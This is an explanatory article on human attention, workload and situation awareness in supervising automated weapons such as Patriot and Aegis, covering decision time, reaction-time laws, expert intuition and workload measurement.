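# Human attention, workload and situation awareness in fast military decision-making

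## What a person supervising a weapon system has to do

Many modern weapon systems do some of their work automatically. Air-defence computers detect and classify aircraft, drones fly planned routes, and battle-management software combines sensor reports and ranks targets for a commander. An operator at a console still controls or supervises these systems, and has to notice what matters, make sense of it and act in time to affect the outcome. Engineering psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have measured the limits of human performance in this kind of work since the 1940s. Their findings now matter to diplomats too, because most states negotiating over autonomous weapons want humans to keep some control.

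Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army fielded in 1984. It is a convenient first example because it can fire either on an operator's command or by itself, and public documents describe its procedures in unusual detail. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which led researchers to study the crews' work closely.

### One engagement, from detection to abort

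A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where a crew of three runs the battle. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes each crew member's job. The tactical control officer protects friendly aircraft, listens to the voice networks and keeps the system's orders and airspace data up to date. The tactical control assistant watches the launchers and presses the switch that starts an engagement. A communications operator handles reports and reminds the other two of things they have missed. A battalion headquarters above them coordinates several batteries.

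The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* gives the fullest public account of the sequence. The Army has upgraded Patriot several times since, so the settings and displays described below are those of 1987.

The radar first searches an assigned sector. The crew normally does not adjust the search, since any change they make can only shrink the coverage, but both they and the battalion need to know where the radar is not searching. When a battery narrowed its search, the sector lines on the battalion's map display did not move, so the supervisor there had to learn of the change from a text alert or a separate status table.

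Once the radar holds an object steadily, the computer opens a track, which represents the moving object on the display and has an identity attached. At this stage, the operator mainly helps the computer deal with jamming. An alert prompts the assistant to compare two radar traces and enter a code for an ordinary target, a "repeater" that sends back false echoes, or "cannot tell". Unanswered alerts come back every minute. The Army advised switching the function off if the alerts got in the way of other work.

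Identification comes next, and every later step depends on it. In automatic identification, the software adds points for friendly signs and subtracts them for hostile ones, using the object's location, speed, jamming and replies to identification friend or foe (IFF), the equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder. It has separate sets of weights for peace, heightened alert and war. A valid reply to one type of query, Mode 4, makes the track a "true friend" whatever its score. Operators can overrule most of the other labels, but to do so sensibly they need to know which safe corridors are active, which weights are in force and which flights to expect. Most of this comes from air tasking orders, airspace orders and special instructions rather than the radar, so someone in the cabin must have read those documents.

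Whether the system may automatically engage a track depends on the track's label and the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets. Under "weapons free" the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" it may engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, though the crew can still fire at a hostile track manually. An operator who has forgotten the current status cannot predict what the system will do with an unknown track.

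For each eligible track the computer works out how long the crew can wait:

*time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile*

If an aircraft could reach an airfield in 50 seconds and the missile needs 20, the crew has 30 seconds left to launch. At zero, a missile launched immediately would just meet the aircraft at the edge of the defended area. A negative value means the aircraft could get there first.

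The computer used these figures to queue targets in a recommended order. It re-sorted the queue every second, but the screen kept the old order until the operator pressed a switch. A blinking track number was the only sign that the displayed list was out of date, so the operator had to read the top line and also notice whether it was still current.

To fire, the assistant presses "engage" before the time to last launch reaches zero. The assistant must also wait for a second countdown, the release time, to reach zero, which means there is a good chance of a hit. The system picks a launcher and sends one last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and certain other valid replies put it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the software skips the check.

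The operator can still abort a missile after launch, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for 35 years. In 1987, turning off the radar's transmissions would also destroy any missile the battery had in flight, but it erased every track the battery held. After the intercept, the software assesses whether the target was destroyed, and the crew should not change that assessment unless they have definite information of their own.

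### In the loop and on the loop

Hawley places control on a continuum. Under manual control, people do most or all of the work. An operator is in the loop when the system acts only after a human authorises the action, and on the loop when the system acts by itself unless a human stops it. Patriot crews are in the loop for firing in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

Hawley uses "on-the-loop" and "supervisory control" as synonyms, but the second term was originally broader. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* that Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who introduced the term, applied it to the whole range between fully manual and fully automatic operation. Supervisory control in this sense means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and intervening when needed. A Patriot crew does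 this even in semi-automatic mode, because software finds, tracks and ranks the target before anyone presses the engage switch. The software usually identifies the target too, because crews can use automatic identification in either firing mode and the U.S. Army preferred it as faster and more consistent. A crew can therefore authorise every shot while relying on an identification that none of them made.

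Switching to automatic mode changes the operator's job more than the screen. The screen still shows a release time, but this is now when the system will fire, rather than when the operator may fire, as in semi-automatic mode. The crew could set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, during which a target had to stay in the queue before the system engaged it. With a setting of zero, no pause was guaranteed. A distracted operator in the loop may leave an enemy bomber unengaged, whereas one on the loop may let the system fire at a friend.

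A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning fighters. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

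Sources differ on how the Army meant crews to use automatic mode. Hawley recalls that guidance at the first fielding told units not to use it, whereas the 1987 manual calls it the preferred mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The guidance and the manual are three years apart, so both accounts may be right. Hawley also remembers that some in the Army favoured automatic operation during development. Although he objects to it in other cases, he accepts it against ballistic missiles because he considers those engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

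### Attention, memory and knowledge

The operator relies on three mental resources. Selective attention is the ability to prioritize some sensory information over the rest. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds. Long-term knowledge is everything the operator has learned, including the shape of a normal flight path and the quirks of the software.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm found in 1988 that people could track about five moving objects among others that looked identical. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported in 2007 that people could track up to eight slow objects, but only one at the fastest speeds. Hearing is also selective, but people sometimes notice what they are trying to ignore. In a small 1959 experiment by Neville Moray, about a third of listeners who were repeating one message noticed their own name in another they were ignoring.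 Theorists still disagree about how much the mind processes what it ignores. An officer listening to several voice networks through a headset may or may not notice a warning on an unattended channel.

The best-known figure for working memory is George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two", from 1956. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when experimenters stop people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into familiar units. Others reject a fixed number and argue that working memory is a resource people spread more thinly as items are added, so that each memory becomes less precise but none is lost entirely. None of these findings gives the number of tracks a person can manage, because they come from laboratory tests with simple, unrelated items, and a console stores a good deal of information for the operator. But Patriot operators still have to collect data from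 many switches and pages, and Graves and colleagues watched crew members write notes and draw diagrams in wax pencil on the radar scope, at a workstation with little room for anything else.

Long-term knowledge has no known practical ceiling, but it takes time to acquire, and the right piece may not come to mind. It also makes the other two resources go further, because an expert can treat as one familiar pattern what a beginner sees as ten separate facts. In the standard example, chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game after looking at it for five seconds, but they lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns, and some later estimates are higher. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* applies the same idea to Patriot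 crews. It defines expertise as going beyond rote battle drills to think critically about an unfolding situation, using extensive technical and tactical knowledge. The chess result suggests that patterns learned from standard drill scenarios may help little when the tracks do something no scenario contained.

### Workload, vigilance and situation awareness

Three further terms describe the operator's state. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Vigilance is staying ready for long periods to detect rare, unpredictable events. Situation awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

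Attention, workload and situation awareness are easy to confuse. An operator who has spent ten minutes answering jamming alerts may have a high workload and poor situation awareness, having missed an unknown track turning towards the airfield. Another may understand the picture perfectly at the start of a shift and, four hours later, miss the one new symbol that changes it.

Workload, vigilance and situation awareness also affect one another. Keeping a picture of the airspace current takes mental capacity, so a heavy workload reduces situation awareness. A lapse of vigilance leaves the picture out of date, and rebuilding it in a hurry adds to the workload at the worst moment. Major General Michael Vane, then the commanding general at the Army's air-defence centre, described the pattern in an email that Hawley quotes: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley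 describes the sustained watching during quiet periods as hard and often stressful mental work. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports disagreement about how badly vigilance suffers outside the laboratory. Some researchers think the laboratory overstates the problem, because real watchkeepers get breaks and laboratory displays are dull. Others expect the problem to grow as automation turns controllers into monitors.

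### Four conditions for effective supervision

An operator can supervise a weapon effectively only if four conditions hold at the same time. The operator must receive the relevant information and understand it, including what the machine is doing and why. The operator must also have enough time to decide and act, and a working means of intervening, such as a switch or command that still changes the outcome.

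Training can supply only part of what a supervisor needs. Drzymala and colleagues define supervisory control in air defence as the operator's capacity to grasp how mission, system and role fit together, set the system up, monitor and interpret it, respond, and adapt when conditions change. Training cannot supply time, which depends on the threat, or a working switch, which depends on the people who designed the equipment.

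Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8, followed by an inability to take in and combine critical information, at 5.6. Attentional tunnelling, which is fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest, scored 4.8, and automation bias, here meaning uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendations, scored 3.0. These are opinions from a small group, and the list did not include shortage of time, so the ranking doesn't show how serious participants consider it compared with the other problems.

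A person at the console can be formally in charge even if any one of the four conditions is missing. US policy has long required "positive human control" of automated air defences, but Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The battalion supervisor lacks information when the sector lines on view no longer match what the radar is searching. A crew lacks understanding when it does not know how the software reached the label "hostile". Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as, in effect, fully automatic. Graves and colleagues found one unit in which a private in the second-lowest enlisted grade routinely worked as the assistant, a job normally done by a sergeant, though rank alone does not show whether that soldier was capable. A crew lacks time when the override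 period is zero, or when the threat is so close that checking the label would mean losing the last chance to fire.

The means of intervention can fail even when everything else works, most obviously with remotely controlled weapons. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the interface, meaning the displays and controls together, as what allows an operator both to monitor a weapon and to override or deactivate it. If a drone's radio link carries video well but commands badly, its operator can see a mistake happen, understand it and have several seconds to act, but still be unable to stop it.

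## How many seconds an engagement leaves for human judgment

Enough time is the easiest to calculate of the four conditions for effective supervision. Patriot's time to last launch is the time until the target arrives minus the interceptor's flight time. The operator has only what remains of that time to think after the radar confirms that an object is real and the computer classifies it, and a call to headquarters can use up the rest.

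### A worked example at sea

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The greatest distance at which the radar can detect it is

*d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)*

where *d* is in kilometres, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The constant 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which RF Essentials, an online reference for radio engineers, multiplies by 4/3 because the atmosphere normally bends a radar beam slightly downwards. Humid air just above the sea can make the real distance longer or shorter.

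These figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship or missile. An antenna 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 m above the water from 27.6 km away. Suppose the radar and computer need 10 seconds to confirm the track, and an interceptor flying at 900 m/s has to meet the missile 8 km from the ship. Suppose also that the officer at the console may fire without asking anyone.

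| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 27.6 km to 8 km | 65.5 s | 23.1 s |
| Sensing and machine processing | 10 s | 10 s |
| Communication | 0 s | 0 s |
| Interceptor flight | 8.9 s | 8.9 s |
| Left for human decision | about 47 s | about 4 s |

The second missile is less than three times as fast as the first, but it leaves the operator less than a tenth of the time, because the radar and the interceptor take the same time against both. Against a missile flying at about 1,040 m/s, the operator would have no time. A 15-second radio exchange with a superior would leave 32 seconds against the slower missile but would end too late against the faster one. Raising the antenna to 40 m lets the radar detect the missile nearly 8 km farther away, which gives the operator about 13 seconds against the faster missile instead of 4.

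The target's altitude makes a far larger difference. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s and 3,000 m would come over the same radar's horizon about 244 km away, almost 16 minutes before it reached the 8 km line. An unidentified aircraft may therefore leave much more time than a sea-skimming missile, although it can be much harder to identify.

### From signal to button press

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared several kinds of reaction. People responded fastest when they knew both the signal and the response in advance, such as pressing a key when a lamp lights. They took longest when any of several signals might appear and each required a different response. Their response times fell in between on a "go/no-go" task, in which a signal may or may not come and the person responds only if it does.

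W. E. Hick, a British psychologist, measured in 1952 how the time to choose grows with the number of alternatives. Each of a participant's ten fingers worked a Morse key, and every five seconds one of ten lamps lit up at random. Hick's law, in its usual form, is

*T = a + b log₂ n*

where *T* is the reaction time, *n* is the number of equally likely alternatives, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the person and the task. The logarithm measures uncertainty in bits, and each doubling of the alternatives adds one bit. In Hick's experiment a bit cost about 200 milliseconds, so going from two alternatives to eight would add 0.4 seconds. If some alternatives are likelier than others, the average *Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)* replaces *log₂ n*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of each one.

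Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, conclude from a review of the experiments that the law holds for simple tasks with roughly 2 to 16 equally likely alternatives. Practice weakens the effect. In one experiment, two months of training reduced the added reaction time from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. The effect almost vanishes when the signal points directly to the response, for example when a key vibrates under the finger that should press it. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear how well the law applies to tasks that involve a lot of decision making. Reaction times in Hick's law experiments seldom exceed one second.

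Operators often have to respond to two signals at nearly the same moment. The second response is then late, typically by several hundred milliseconds, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes it to a bottleneck in choosing actions. People can perceive a second signal while handling the first, but they cannot choose both responses at once. If choosing the first response takes 300 milliseconds and the second signal comes 100 milliseconds after the first, the second choice starts about 200 milliseconds late. Pashler thinks the bottleneck probably also affects retrieval from memory. An operator answering a question over the headset may therefore be slower to recall the current weapons control status, as well as slower to press a switch.

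Even with these delays, 4 seconds is enough to see a signal and press a button, but it leaves little time to gather evidence first.

### Why faster decisions contain more errors

In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. Researchers now call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), most of them explain it with models in which a person accumulates evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. Each glance adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. A lower threshold produces a quicker answer but leaves less time for the misleading evidence to cancel out, so a few misleading glances at the start can make the answer wrong.

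Suppose an operator has to decide whether a track is hostile or friendly, considers both equally likely at first, and receives one cue per second that is right two times out of three. Each cue then doubles the odds of the answer it points to.

| Odds the operator waits for | Average time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 1 | 14 s | 1 in 33 |
| 8 to 1 | 7 s | 1 in 9 |
| 4 to 1 | 3.6 s | 1 in 5 |

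These numbers are also illustrative. The 47 seconds available against the slower missile would usually be enough for the most cautious of these policies. The 4 seconds available against the faster one are enough only for the least cautious policy, and only on average.

Prior expectations also matter. Suppose an intelligence report has convinced the operator that a track is twice as likely to be hostile as friendly. If the operator is waiting for odds of 4 to 1, one more hostile cue would be enough, and a friendly aircraft's first cue would look hostile one time in three.

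Some researchers proposed instead that people in a hurry mix pure guesses with careful decisions. A 1971 experiment by Yellott supported this idea, using an easy choice between colours. Swensson then had people make a harder comparison, between rectangles, and set aside the answers that were probably guesses. Accuracy in the remaining answers still varied with response time, which the guessing theory could not explain.

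An operator watching a radar display may wait and learn nothing, although the accumulation model assumes that waiting brings new evidence. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that a naval officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intentions. Two or three are rarely enough, because threatening and harmless aircraft often look alike. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft that slows down may be preparing to aim, or it may have an innocent reason. Hutchins and colleagues argue that changes over time are more informative than a single reading. Understanding a track therefore partly depends on waiting for the aircraft to do something, and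 neither practice nor a better switch can shorten that wait.

### Authorising a shot and vetoing one

Pressing a button takes about as long whether it authorises a shot or stops one. Even a careful operator who runs out of time will fail in the same way as a distracted one, missing threats if in the loop and letting mistaken shots through if on the loop.

A veto can give the operator more time to decide. In the example of the faster missile, suppose the system launches at the last possible moment and the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. The interceptor's 8.9 seconds of flight then count as decision time, so the operator has about 13 seconds instead of 4. But an operator who wrongly aborts late in the flight leaves the ship with almost no defence, because the missile will hit the ship about 9 seconds after passing the 8 km line.

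In both arrangements, the operator judges a proposal from a machine. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, warned about this in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993). He argued that people who think of a plan themselves can usually draw on experience to judge its weaknesses, but a plan from a decision-support system is likely to come without that background. An operator with 4 seconds has no time to ask for it.

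### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

In the calculation with cues and odds, each decision is a fresh weighing of two answers. Klein's research suggests that experienced people seldom decide this way, and it is the main argument against the view that a few seconds are never enough for human judgment.

In the 1980s, he and two colleagues interviewed fire commanders about the hardest urban fires they had fought. The researchers expected that commanders under time pressure would compare just two options, but the commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options.

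Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. An experienced person first recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. This brings to mind which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what people usually do in such a case. The person then imagines carrying out the usual action. If it would work, they do it, and if it would nearly work, they adjust it. They turn to another action only if the first has a flaw they cannot fix. If events don't unfold as expected, they reassess the situation. Throughout, they look for the first option that works rather than the best one.

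Klein (2008) reports that commanders used this strategy in roughly 80% to 90% of the decisions he studied. He and his colleagues also tested the model's prediction that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually good enough. They asked chess players to think aloud, and the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance.

In one of Klein's examples, an American cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship in the Persian Gulf in 1988 when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer each time. The leading pilot locked his fire-control radar on to one of the ships, which would have justified shooting him down. The cruiser's commander tried to imagine a pilot attacking in this way and could not. The Iranians were making themselves conspicuous and running radars that they normally used sparingly because they had trouble maintaining them. He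 could explain all of this as harassment. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings and told his crew to look out for the sharp turn that follows a missile release. He also set the minimum distance at which he would fire. The fighters eventually left.

The commander did much of his thinking while the fighters circled, so that any later decision to fire would depend mainly on a distance or a turn that his crew could spot at once. However, some missiles can stay active only briefly before their batteries run down, so a commander who readies them too early may not have them when they are needed. A crew has no time to prepare when a sea-skimming missile appears at 27 km, unless they already expect an attack.

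### How naval officers decide

The cruiser carried Aegis, a US Navy system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The Navy paid for research on decision-making under stress after another Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel and collected 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was happening rather than what to do about it. The personnel made these decisions by matching what they saw to familiar patterns or by building a story that explained the events. When they chose a course of action, 95% of the options came from recognition, and they compared several options in only 5% of these decisions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress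 (TADMUS) decision support system*, break the results down further and attribute 87% of situation assessment to pattern matching and 12% to story building.

These percentages describe how officers decide but not how often they are right. The officers also recalled the incidents from memory, and people often explain their own decisions poorly afterwards.

Morrison and colleagues describe mistakes that experienced teams made in simulations of demanding coastal missions. Team members recalled track 7003 as track 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. Some formed an early view of how dangerous a track was and kept it regardless of new information. This last mistake is especially damaging to Klein's argument, because in his model people correct a wrong first impression by noticing that events don't match their expectations.

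### When fast intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein spent much of his documenting its successes. They began a joint project expecting to disagree and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what is happening or about to happen. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

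Feeling confident in a judgment does not show that it is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

In air defence, speed and trajectory are good evidence that an object is a ballistic missile. Altitude and speed are much weaker evidence of what an aircraft's pilot intends, and an enemy pilot may be trying to mislead. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities in which the cues are valid although the outcome is uncertain, but this is too general for air defence.

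The comparison with poker fails more clearly when it comes to practice. A serious player sees thousands of hands and soon learns how each one ends. Many air-defence operators will never face a real attack, and those who do may get little feedback. The commander who held his fire against the F-4s never found out for certain what their pilots intended. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example involving firefighters, the group on which Klein built his model. Experienced firefighters may misjudge a burning skyscraper if its supports have lost their heat shielding, because they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

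Simulators can supply hundreds of attacks with immediate feedback, but the scenario writers decide which cues indicate an attack. If almost every unidentified track in training turns out to be hostile, crews will learn to treat unidentified tracks as hostile, and near a civilian air route they could shoot down an airliner. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" if experience in it teaches the wrong lesson. His example was an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

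A person can also be skilled at only part of a job. An operator who watches the same airspace for weeks gets plenty of practice at recognising ordinary traffic and almost none at recognising an attack. The operator's feeling that a track is unusual therefore deserves more trust than a feeling that it is hostile. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of genuine expertise. An air defence operator who notices this has good reason to look for more evidence, if there is time.

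Giving the decision to software solves only part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein find that algorithms do better than people in highly predictable settings, where human attention occasionally lapses, which supports automatic fire against ballistic missiles. Algorithms also do better when cues are weak, because they use those cues consistently. But designers can build a good algorithm only if they have similar past cases to work from and conditions are unlikely to change, and neither is true of ambiguous aircraft in a new conflict. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to supervise the algorithms that replace human judgment, but warn that supervisors tend to become passive once an algorithm is in charge.

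## Mental workload: how it is measured and what overload does

An operator may have enough time to make a decision but not enough attention. Workload depends on the person's capacity as well as the task's demands, so the same engagement can overload a trainee who has to search for every switch and leave an experienced operator with attention to spare. People also respond to rising demand by trying harder, which keeps their performance steady until they have no more effort to give. Observers therefore can't tell from a crew's good results how close it is to failing.

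### Why two visual tasks interfere

Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that all mental work draws on a single pool of effort. A single pool has trouble explaining why some pairs of tasks interfere far more than other, equally hard pairs. Around 1980 the American psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed several pools instead. In his multiple-resource model, perceiving and thinking use different resources from responding, and spatial material such as a map uses different resources from words. The model also separates seeing from hearing and, within vision, separates reading text or recognising an object from the broad peripheral vision that keeps a person oriented. Tasks interfere more the harder they are and the more resources they share.

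In a 2002 version of the model, Wickens gave each pair of activities a conflict score between 0 and 1. He started at 0.2, since any two tasks interfere a little, and generally added 0.2 for each feature they share. Watching two maps for movement scores 0.8, because both tasks are perceptual, visual and spatial. Watching a map while reading a message scores 0.6, and watching it while listening to the same message scores 0.4. The model therefore predicts that someone watching drone video will miss less if colleagues speak their reports than if they type them. The scores come from counting shared features, so they can rank combinations of tasks but cannot predict how many events an operator will miss.

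Operators can also receive information through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored simulated self-driving cars and drones for collisions. They rated their own situation awareness higher when a vest vibrated on the side of the hazard, and the vest did not raise their workload. Such ratings tend to reflect confidence more than knowledge, but Wang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch improved performance, most of all under high workload.

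Two visual tasks interfere with each other partly because the eye sees fine detail only in a patch about two degrees across. Nobody can read a chat window and inspect a video at the same instant, even if the brain could process both. Listeners may also drop a visual task to attend to speech, because they have to take it in as it arrives, whereas a typed message stays on the screen.

The psychologist David Navon objected in 1984 that the idea of resources may explain nothing. Researchers infer that two tasks use separate resources because they don't interfere, and then cite the separate resources to explain the lack of interference. The bottleneck that Pashler describes is also hard to reconcile with Wickens's theory, because it delays the second of two responses even when one signal is a sound and the other a light. In a 2001 experiment by David Strayer and William Johnston, people doing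 a simulated driving task missed more than twice as many traffic signals while talking on the phone, whether it was handheld or hands-free. Driving is mostly visual and manual, and conversation is auditory and vocal, so under Wickens's theory they should interfere fairly little. Listening to the radio didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the interference comes from working out what to say. Giving operators information through a headset instead of on a display therefore probably helps, but much less if they have to think about it and reply.

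### The weak evidence on underload

Many textbooks show performance as an inverted U, poor when people have too little to do, best in the middle and poor again when they have too much. They usually cite a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the lighter of two boxes by giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with a medium shock. When the difference was obvious, they learned faster the stronger the shock. Each group contained only a few mice, and the experiment measured how quickly they learned under punishment. Later writers replaced the shock with "arousal", then with stress or workload.

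The curve is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can explain any effect of extra demand by saying that people started on the left side of the curve if it helped, or on the right if it hurt. Peter Hancock and Joel Warm suggested in 1989 that performance stays level across a wide middle range of demand and falls only towards the extremes. If they are right, designers have no single ideal level of workload to aim for.

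Mark Young and Neville Stanton offered a more specific account in 2002, called malleable attentional resources theory. They proposed that a person's capacity shrinks when a task demands little, leaving less capacity to deal with a sudden emergency. Their evidence came from a driving simulator in which automation controlled the speed, the steering or both. Drivers used their spare time to judge whether pairs of rotated figures matched. The more automation they had, the fewer correct answers they gave for each second spent looking at the figures, which Young and Stanton took as a sign of reduced capacity. But drivers with nothing else to do may look at the figures for longer because they are in no hurry, which would also lower that rate, so the theory remains plausible but unproven.

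Workload can be high even during quiet periods, as Hawley observed of Patriot crews. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, attributes the high workload of quiet watches to boredom.

### Ratings, spare capacity and signals from the body

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most widely used questionnaire on workload. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six scales from 0 to 100. The operator also compares the scales two at a time and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. The overall score is

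*workload = Σ (rating × weight) / 15*

An operator might give these invented answers after a busy half-hour of air defence:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
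| **Total** | | **15** | **1,105** |

The weighted score is 1,105 / 15, or about 74. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives a lower score of 58, mostly because sitting at a console takes little physical work. The weights are also flawed, because anyone who answers the comparisons consistently produces weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One scale is therefore always ignored, even if it only narrowly lost each comparison. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, also find problems with this way of setting weights.

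Hart reviewed 550 studies, of which 29 had compared the weighted and unweighted versions. Some found the unweighted version more sensitive, some less sensitive and some equally sensitive, "so it seems you can take your pick", Hart wrote. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), an online experiment with several versions of the questionnaire, favours weighting, concluding that the full version gives more insight with a reasonable burden on participants.

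Ratings come from memory and cannot show the minute in which an operator ran out of capacity, but a secondary task can. In a common version, a light or vibration comes every three to five seconds and the participant presses a button. Slow or missed presses mean that the main task has left little spare capacity. However, the extra task adds to the workload it measures, and some people will neglect the main task to do it well. If Wickens is right, it also registers only the load on resources that both tasks share, so a test that uses sounds may not detect visual overload. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by timing a minor duty the operator already has, such as acknowledging routine radio calls.

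Measuring workload from physical signals requires no extra task. The pupils widen slightly when people think hard, though they react far more to light. People blink less when a visual task is demanding. Mental effort usually raises the heart rate and makes the intervals between beats more regular, but fear can do the same, and talking also changes the pattern. As the load on working memory grows, electrodes on the scalp pick up stronger slow waves over the front of the head and weaker alpha waves towards the back. Eye and jaw movements easily contaminate these recordings.

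Different measures of workload often give different results for the same person. In a 2015 study, Gerald Matthews and colleagues collected workload ratings and eye, heart and brain recordings from 150 people operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Most of the measures changed when the task became harder, but they correlated weakly with one another, so a participant could look overloaded on one and comfortable on another. Some signals also reverse when the load becomes too high. In a 1996 experiment by Eric Granholm and colleagues, people's pupils widened as they memorised longer strings of digits, then began to shrink once the string exceeded what they could remember. A computer that uses wide pupils to detect overload might therefore misclassify an operator who has just given up as coping well.

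Workload ratings also may not match performance. An operator who tries harder may perform better but report a higher workload. Reported workload may also fall because an operator has stopped doing half the job without telling anyone.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold between high and excessive workload. Hart, who calls this threshold the elusive "redline", thought in 2006 that they were a long way from a useful one. People rate a task partly by comparing it with what they did just before, and some never use the ends of the scale. A crew that gives a score of 74 may therefore have had an easier hour than one that gives 60. A procurement rule such as "workload must stay below 70" would mean little unless tests of the same kind of crew on the same tasks had also shown the score at which performance breaks down.

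### What overloaded people do

People usually respond to overload by changing how they work. Jean-Claude Sperandio studied French air traffic controllers around 1970 and found that, as the number of aircraft rose, they considered fewer details about each one and relied more on standard routes. Shedding work this way is sensible if people drop the right things, but overloaded people also lose information without choosing to.

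In 2012 Frédéric Dehais and colleagues reported an experiment in which participants steered a ground robot while searching for a target. At the critical moment the robot's battery ran low and its software began driving it back to base. The display showed the fault, but nine of the 13 participants did not understand what was happening and kept working on the target. Their heart rates rose and their gaze moved around the display less. This fixation on one task is called attentional tunnelling, and the Patriot crews in the study by Drzymala and colleagues also considered it a danger.

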